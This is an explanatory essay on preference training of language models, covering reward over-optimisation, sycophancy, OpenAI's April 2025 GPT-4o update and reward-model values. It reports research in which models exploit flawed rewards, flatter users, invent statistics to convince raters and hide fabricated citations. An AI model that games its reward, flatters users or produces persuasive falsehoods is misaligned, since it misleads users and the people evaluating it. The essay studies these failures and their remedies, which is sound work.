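An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen even when the reward model looks sound. Suppose the reference model writes a good condolence letter 49% of the time, a passable one 49% of the time, and one that apologises in every line 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model is mostly right, but it has a weakness for apologies, so it scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On 98% of the letters it ranks perfectly. The exact solution then gives:

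| β | Share of apologetic letters | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training helps, mostly by making the language model more likely to write the good letter instead of the passable one. With stronger training, the model learns to exploit the high scores that apologies receive. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress throughout. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies and the language model exploited this until training collapsed.

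Measuring the effect properly is expensive, since people would have to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. Then they optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

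The gold score rose at first and later fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. If d is the square root of the KL, these curves fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method (this b is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.5, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when the KL is about 7 and returns to 0, no better than before training, when the KL is about 55. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with 60,000.

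Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error produce this shape. The first is noise: some answers score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, so picking high scorers raises quality less than it raises the score. If quality and noise vary equally, about half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this simple kind slows improvement but can't make quality fall. The fall probably comes from the second kind of error, which arises when the policy moves to answers unlike any in the comparisons. A reward model that has learned to favour length, for example, may keep rewarding longer answers well beyond the length anyone wants to read. The researchers had seen policies exploit length in this way in other experiments.

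Several of their other findings are useful to developers:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and peaked at almost the same KL.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a safe KL for one method says little about the other.
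- The KL penalty let the proxy score climb higher for a given KL but didn't improve the gold score. It acted like stopping early. The researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

The gold model is itself a model, so the experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the labels it was trained on, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

### What later work confirms and revises

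The basic pattern has held up across training methods and model sizes, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and its relatives, which use no separate reward model, over-optimise too. It also reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

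*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this rise and fall in quality is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the shape of the curve depends on which mistakes the reward model makes. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting harder does no damage. With other mistakes, quality can decline from the start, or fall first and recover later. A developer who has seen scores and quality rise together therefore can't tell from the curve alone how much further the score can rise before quality falls.

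Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects all this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons. If the KL is the smaller of the two, the policy has room to improve. Once the KL passes log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide it any further, and additional pressure risks over-optimisation.

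The achievable gain grows only slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats of KL divergence.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The square root fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. The rule also held reasonably well when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

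The case for strongly diminishing returns is good, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences and trained no policies; they selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. Because reinforcement learning uses KL so differently from best-of-n, it would be unwise to rely on log M as the budget for a real training run.

### Noticing the turn

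The reward can't show when over-optimisation begins, because it rises both before and after that point. The most direct check is to have raters compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy), without telling them which is which. If the reward has risen but raters pick the newer answers less than half the time, training has probably gone too far. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a small decline is easy to miss. The comparisons also can't reveal a fault that raters like, such as flattery. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks as well.

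Some signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model are easy to check. The best known is average answer length. A developer can also count stock phrases, such as apologies, and read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers. A sudden jump in KL divergence also suggests that the policy has found something new to exploit.

But a low KL is no guarantee. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained with GRPO on legal questions, against a reward that turned out to be a poor guide to correctness:

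| Training step | KL | Reward | Accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

Accuracy had dropped by a third before the logged KL reached 0.01, less than a tenth of the way through training. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training. The answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and more legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work as they became less reliable. The decline was easy to measure because legal questions have checkable answers, whereas only readers would have noticed a similar decline in condolence letters.

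### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A developer saves checkpoints during training and releases the one that people judge best, even if later ones score higher. With best-of-n, the equivalent is to choose from fewer answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this kind of restraint "hedging" and offers an algorithm for finding the right amount.

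Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same strange answer. The result depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary good letter 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and give a letter full of apologies 3.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The apologetic letter wins on average score, 1.23 to 1.0. If the lowest score is used instead, the good letter wins, 0.9 to 0.2. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed such ensembles as a remedy. Ensembles help less when the reward models share a mistake, which is likely if they all learned from comparisons in which the longer answer usually won.

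Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the gold score in proportion to log k. By that estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and even smaller reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model supplied the preferences, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Heavy training pushed the gold score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at a high KL. Most of the improvement had come by the third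 round, and some over-optimisation remained in every setup the researchers tried.

Their comparison of methods gives some practical advice:

- Keep all the old comparisons and add the new ones. This did better than using only the newest or a sample of fixed size.
- Restart the policy from the reference model each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.
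- Don't expect much from averaging the old and new reward models. It was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles did improve with larger reward models.

All the models were tiny by current standards, and the gold model's judgments, unlike those of human raters, were not affected by fatigue and did not change over time. Still, the advice to restart makes sense for larger models too, because a policy that has almost stopped writing ordinary letters gives raters few of them to choose.

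### Combining preferences with checkers

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, puts preference tuning, with RLHF or DPO, before reinforcement learning with a checker. Preference tuning shapes how the assistant answers, and the later stage improves its success at maths, code and multi-step tasks.

Some training recipes omit the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that uses only verifiable rewards, because every prompt in the training data has a clear programmatic check. The developers saw no reason to add a reward model, whose noise could obscure the signal from those checks.

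*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, includes an RLHF stage but collects no new human judgements. It uses the prompts from Anthropic's public dataset but not the raters' choices, and scores the policy's answers with an existing open reward model. The developers subtract a penalty proportional to length, and track average length and the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. That score can show whether improvement carries over to new requests, but people would still have to confirm that the answers are better. Reusing a reward model easily passes on the preferences it was trained on, so people who may never have heard of this assistant influence how it behaves.

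A developer can also add the two kinds of reward together in a single stage, as *FLOORA* (2026) does for a language model for architectural design. But if the rewards are on different scales, one can outweigh the other. Suppose a checker gives a condolence letter 1 point for the right funeral date and 0 for a wrong one. A lovely letter with the wrong date and a reward-model score of 2.1 gets 2.1 in total, while a stiff letter with the right date and a reward-model score of 0.3 gets 1.3, so training favours the letter with the wrong date.

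One solution is to squeeze the reward model's scores into the range from 0 to 1. With the logistic function, 2.1 becomes 0.89 and 0.3 becomes 0.57. The totals are then 0.89 and 1.57, and no letter with the wrong date can beat one with the right date. But squeezing also shrinks the differences between good letters. The gap of 0.7 between scores of 2.1 and 1.4 becomes 0.09, so with the same β, training pushes the policy much less strongly towards the better letter. FLOORA's developers noticed that normalising the scores had this effect, so they tried several scales and compared the results.

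## Why honesty is harder to reward than helpfulness

A program can check the funeral date in a condolence letter only if someone has given it the right date. Most factual claims in an assistant's answers have no such reference, so a rater has to judge them by reading, and a false claim can read just as well as a true one.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the speaker believes and conveys how confident they really are. A man who gives the wrong date for a funeral because the newspaper misprinted it is being honest, even though the date is false. Making up a date would not be honest, even if it happened to be right.

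Nobody can look up what a language model believes, so Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's truthfulness instead of its honesty. Researchers can still get some idea of what a model holds to be true by asking it the same question several times or in several ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A model that knew the date would have repeated it, so these answers were guesses, and a correct guess would have been no more honest than a wrong one.

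Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a clearer test with 15 famous poems. They first confirmed that five AI assistants could name each poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem while attributing it to someone else. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that had correctly named Donne went along with the false attribution, so ignorance can't explain its error.

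### What a rater can see

Raters can often judge helpfulness from the reply alone. If a man is panicking about his presentation, a rater can see whether the reply gives him a plan for the evening and whether he could follow it. But if the reply adds that audiences rarely notice a speaker's nerves, the rater may not know whether this is true. She also can't tell whether the model would have agreed with a man who insisted that audiences always notice.

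The reward goes to whatever seems true to the rater in the time she has. People tend to believe claims that agree with their own views, or that are confident and detailed, so her mistakes don't cancel out over thousands of comparisons as random ones partly would. A policy can learn to make such claims without becoming any more accurate.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added that he wasn't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

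To see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users, researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

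The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one they prepared three replies to a user who believed it:

- a bare correction;
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong;
- a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, which a reward model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so the agreeable replies may have scored higher simply because they were fuller. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above the agreeable replies. But for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeable replies scored higher 45% of the time.

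Raters showed a similar pattern. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want a response that agreed with them.

### A retest in 2026

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or needs to hear something else. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items.

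They applied this to three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's public dataset, votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose comparisons come from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Users' claims | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
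|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is right. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. This weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since Chatbot Arena users are asked which answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

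A small bias in the comparisons can have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, or odds of about 1.43 to 1. If a reward model learned from this to reward agreement itself, then under the Bradley-Terry model an agreeable answer would score log 1.43, or about 0.355, more than an otherwise identical answer. With a β of 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.355 ÷ 0.1), or about 35. A good reward model would also reward correctness, which would work against this bias when the user is wrong.

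Preference data is not the only source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges instructed to either stress or play down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the user's question raised it by about 7 points. That test involved no reward model, so a developer could correct the preference data and still have a sycophantic assistant.

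### How people rate flattery about themselves

Honesty is harder to reward in advice about a quarrel than in answers about a misconception, because there may be no fact for a rater to look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

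The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to endorse or criticise their actions.

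Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering models more and were about 13% more willing to use them again. Yet these models seem to have given them worse advice. Participants who discussed their own conflicts with the flattering model were afterwards 25% more convinced they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking users whether an answer was honest would not necessarily prevent flattery from being rewarded.

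Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show how often people would choose flattery over criticism in a direct comparison. The critical replies also disapproved outright, and gentler ones might have done better. An endorsement also isn't necessarily dishonest. To show that one was, researchers would need to check whether the same model also endorsed the other person when he told his side of the story.

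### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user who clicks thumbs-up is also rating a single answer, often one about himself. OpenAI had used such clicks before, but in April 2025 it added a reward signal based on them to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

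OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account a few days later, it explained that it had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, which had each looked helpful alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI believed that the thumbs-up data had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

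OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check their suspicion, and it released the update because users had responded well. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, since both measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials go well.

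This is the best-documented case of users' approval making a widely used assistant less honest, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's early assessment of its own product. The company did not publish a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that signal caused.

### Wrong answers that convince

Flattery appeals to what people want to be true, but training can also make wrong answers more convincing to raters who have no stake in the answer and are trying hard to find mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

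In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and didn't tell the readers or students whether an answer came from before or after training.

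The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of the same task and with a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which was roughly how the students checked them. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer.

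| Training reward | Change in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, people's overall error rate went from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

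Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and came with evidence that looked better. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented economic statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests a student had time to write.

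A model can learn to give convincing wrong answers without any intention to deceive, because training makes approved answers more likely and people approve a wrong answer only if it convinces them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people much less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

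The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement. People with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors. But most users who click thumbs-up probably check the answer less carefully than someone who spends three minutes on it with the source at hand.

### Why guessing pays

Honesty also requires a model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how tests are scored. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average. Even one with a 5% chance earns 0.05, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

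Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. With a probability p of being right,

expected score = p − c × (1 − p)

If c is 3, the model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and should say that it doesn't know. It should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In general, to make a model answer only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t ÷ (1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

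| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Expected score at 60% sure | Expected score at 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty for wrong answers can determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose both correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Without a penalty, the second model scores 70 to the first's 60, despite giving 30 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the second scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the first still scores 60.

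Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score it below a decent answer with some invented content. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and stating the penalty in each question to make clear how confident a model should be before answering. The arithmetic is sound, but they don't test whether changing the benchmarks would make models more honest. Someone would also have to choose the penalties, and a wrong drug dose should presumably carry a larger one than a wrong birthday.

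Raters who can't check the facts create a stronger incentive to guess than these benchmarks do. The benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", but a rater who finds any definite date more helpful than an admission of ignorance will score a wrong date higher. Telling raters to reward humility doesn't give them the missing knowledge, and it may just teach the model to sound humble, as when InstructGPT declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

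### Where preference training has helped

Still, training on preferences has often made models more truthful. InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt supplied the facts. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF, AI feedback and DPO with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results on sycophancy. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat such misattributions and to praise work that users said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

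The most likely explanation is that preference training improves truthfulness where raters can recognise the truth. Most raters know that the moon landings happened, and can see when a summary contradicts the document beside it. They are much less likely to spot a subtle error in a long argument, or a false belief they share with the user. This would also explain why Sharma and colleagues' raters did worse on harder misconceptions. If this explanation is right, truthfulness can improve on familiar tests while getting worse on questions that nobody in the process can check.

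### Giving raters more help

The obvious remedy is to give raters sources, time and expert help. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge could achieve. They told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had different scorers pick the best reply. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred truthful replies still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful replies. Better judgement could therefore remove much but not all of the problem.

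Real raters will fall short of that. Wen and colleagues' readers had the source in front of them and were still fooled, so a source is of limited use to someone without time to study it. More time may not be enough either. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet training against it made wrong answers much more convincing. Those people had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, and the policy may have learned to exploit weaknesses that those arguments never exposed. If so, careful raters would need to keep judging the policy's latest answers.

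A language model can also help the rater by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of help but did not try it, and they point out that most studies of it have not used subtle, misleading errors. For now, it makes sense to reserve careful checking for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm and let ordinary raters judge the rest.

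### Rewarding accurate confidence

Where the right answer is known, a developer can reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions.

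Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. This is what it can expect for different statements of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The model earns the highest expected reward by stating its confidence accurately, so the developer can encourage accurate reporting without seeing that confidence directly. The model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, because that would earn exactly 0. An accurate report has an expected reward of p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

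Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.37 with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On maths problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

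The benefit was smaller on six kinds of questions that the first model had not trained on. The calibration error there was still large at 0.21, though much lower than 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any training. A well-calibrated model also can't necessarily tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated. On the original type of question, Damani and colleagues' model gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

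This is the best-tested of the remedies, and a developer with a large set of checkable questions has little reason not to try it. It can't directly reward honesty about things with no known answer, such as whether a poem is good. The model also always gives an answer, so someone still has to decide how confident it must be before a user sees that answer.

### Rewarding admissions separately

An admission of fault usually makes an answer look worse. Suppose a user asks for three studies about sleep, and the policy finds two and invents a third. The reward model might score the answer at 0.5 if it discloses that the third study is invented, and at 2.0 if it doesn't. Training on those scores teaches the policy not to disclose its fabrications.

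OpenAI proposes asking for the admission separately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a confession as a second output, apart from the answer to the user, in which the model reports whether it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. The answer about sleep would keep its score of 2.0, and the policy would earn extra reward for reporting the invented study. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI added this step to GPT-5's training in a quarter of cases.

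Even when separate rewards remove the reason to hide a fault, the model can still gain by committing it, since the invented study helps the answer score 2.0. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding out what went wrong than for making the original answers honest. They also depend on a judge who can tell whether they are accurate, and a model won't confess to a false claim it believes.

### A separate honesty score

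A developer could also score honesty separately from helpfulness, as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, then had Claude 2's reward model score the result. Answers picked with this score were consistently less sycophantic than those picked with the ordinary score. But the new score still depended on the reward model's ability to recognise true answers, and on the misconceptions it did much worse than a perfect judge.

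Some parts of honesty can be measured without knowing the truth. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, with or without a remark such as "I wrote this". The quality of a poem doesn't depend on who wrote it, so if the comments become kinder, the user's remark is the cause. A developer could turn this into a score by generating comments with and without the remark and penalising the difference. The score would need exceptions, because a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, as when a nurse questions a dose, and it would miss a model that flatters everyone equally.

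A separate honesty score still needs a weight. If the weight is too low, users' approval will outweigh honesty, and if it is too high, the assistant may become needlessly harsh or refuse to commit to an answer. The right weight can also change when a developer adds other rewards, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, which is a reason to repeat the sycophancy test after every change to the rewards.

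## Why a reward model carries particular values, and how to find out which

An assistant can correct a user who has the wrong date for a funeral, because there is a right date. Suppose instead that a woman writes that her mother can no longer live alone, she has just been offered a job abroad, and she doesn't know what to do. The policy writes two replies. Both are accurate and kind, and both mention home carers and the price of flights. Reply A leans towards staying, because other jobs will come up and she won't get these years with her mother back. Reply B leans towards going, because her mother would probably want her to have a life of her own, and she can arrange good care from a distance.

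People will disagree about which reply is better, and a reward model has to give each of them a number.

### From a disagreement to a ranking

A program can check the price of a flight, but not what a daughter owes her mother. That question may have a right answer, but developers can't look it up, so they can't use it in training. Collecting more votes would show how many people prefer each reply, but not whether people in the minority are wrong.

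If A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9, training makes A more likely relative to B. A tie is also a value judgment, because it treats the two replies as equally good, which someone who thinks it shameful to leave a sick parent would reject. Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, equal rewards leave the odds between two replies the same as in the reference model. If the reference model wrote B twice as often as A, the trained policy will too, so the model's earlier training determines which reply is more likely.

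The developer might prefer a reply C, which sets out both options and recommends neither. Ranking C first is also a value judgment, since some people would find the reply respectful and others would say she asked for advice and didn't get any. Leaving such questions out of the comparisons doesn't help much, because the reward model will still score answers to them.

The ranking of A and B has four main sources:

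- The instructions. Raters who have to pick the more comforting reply may choose B because it eases her guilt. If they have to pick the one she would be grateful for in ten years, more of them may choose A.
- The raters. People who expect to look after their parents at home will probably choose A more often than people who moved away for work at 22.
- The pooling rule. If six raters out of ten slightly prefer A and the other four find it manipulative, a majority vote puts A first, while a rule that counts strength of feeling may put B first.
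- The base model. Before it has processed a single comparison, a language model already links good advice with some words more than others, and training on comparisons may not undo this.

Changing any one of these can reverse the ranking while the other three stay the same, and none of them has a neutral setting, so in that sense no reward model is neutral. Some rankings are still less arbitrary than others. A developer can justify putting A first by showing that most of the assistant's users would want that, but not by citing the base model he happened to download.

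The choice of prompts matters too, because raters can only compare replies to the prompts in the dataset. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, customers joined from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. InstructGPT's developers disclosed all this and wrote that they were not claiming that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of preferences.

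### Most comparisons are uncontroversial

Most requests involve no conflict like the one in the example of the woman and her mother. InstructGPT offers some evidence of this. The second, unscreened group of raters, who had contributed nothing to the training data, preferred its answers to those of earlier models about as often as the original raters did. This fits with how well its reward models predicted the choices of raters they hadn't learned from.

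This is good evidence that the assistant had learned more than the quirks of 40 contractors. Almost anyone would want many of its improvements. When a prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. People who disagree about religion, politics and family obligations can agree on which response is better.

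The result is much weaker evidence about contested questions. Both groups of raters came from the same two suppliers, so they may have had similar views. An average over all requests can also hide a disagreement about a few of them. Suppose two groups agree on 97% of requests and take opposite sides on the other 3%. If the first group prefers the new model's answers 85% of the time, including every contested one, the second group will prefer them 82% of the time. InstructGPT's figure of 85% had a margin of error of 3 points, so a test of that size couldn't reliably tell these groups apart. An assistant that handled 100 million requests a day would give the answer the first group prefers to 3 million contested requests.

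For most requests it hardly matters whose values the reward model carries, but it matters a lot for a small share of them, which tend to be the ones people care about most.

### Several scores instead of one

A developer could also fit separate scores to different groups, such as people who would want reply A and people who would want reply B, and let users choose between them. This might well be better than a single score for the woman with the job offer. InstructGPT's developers similarly suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, but pointed out that such models could still affect everyone else.

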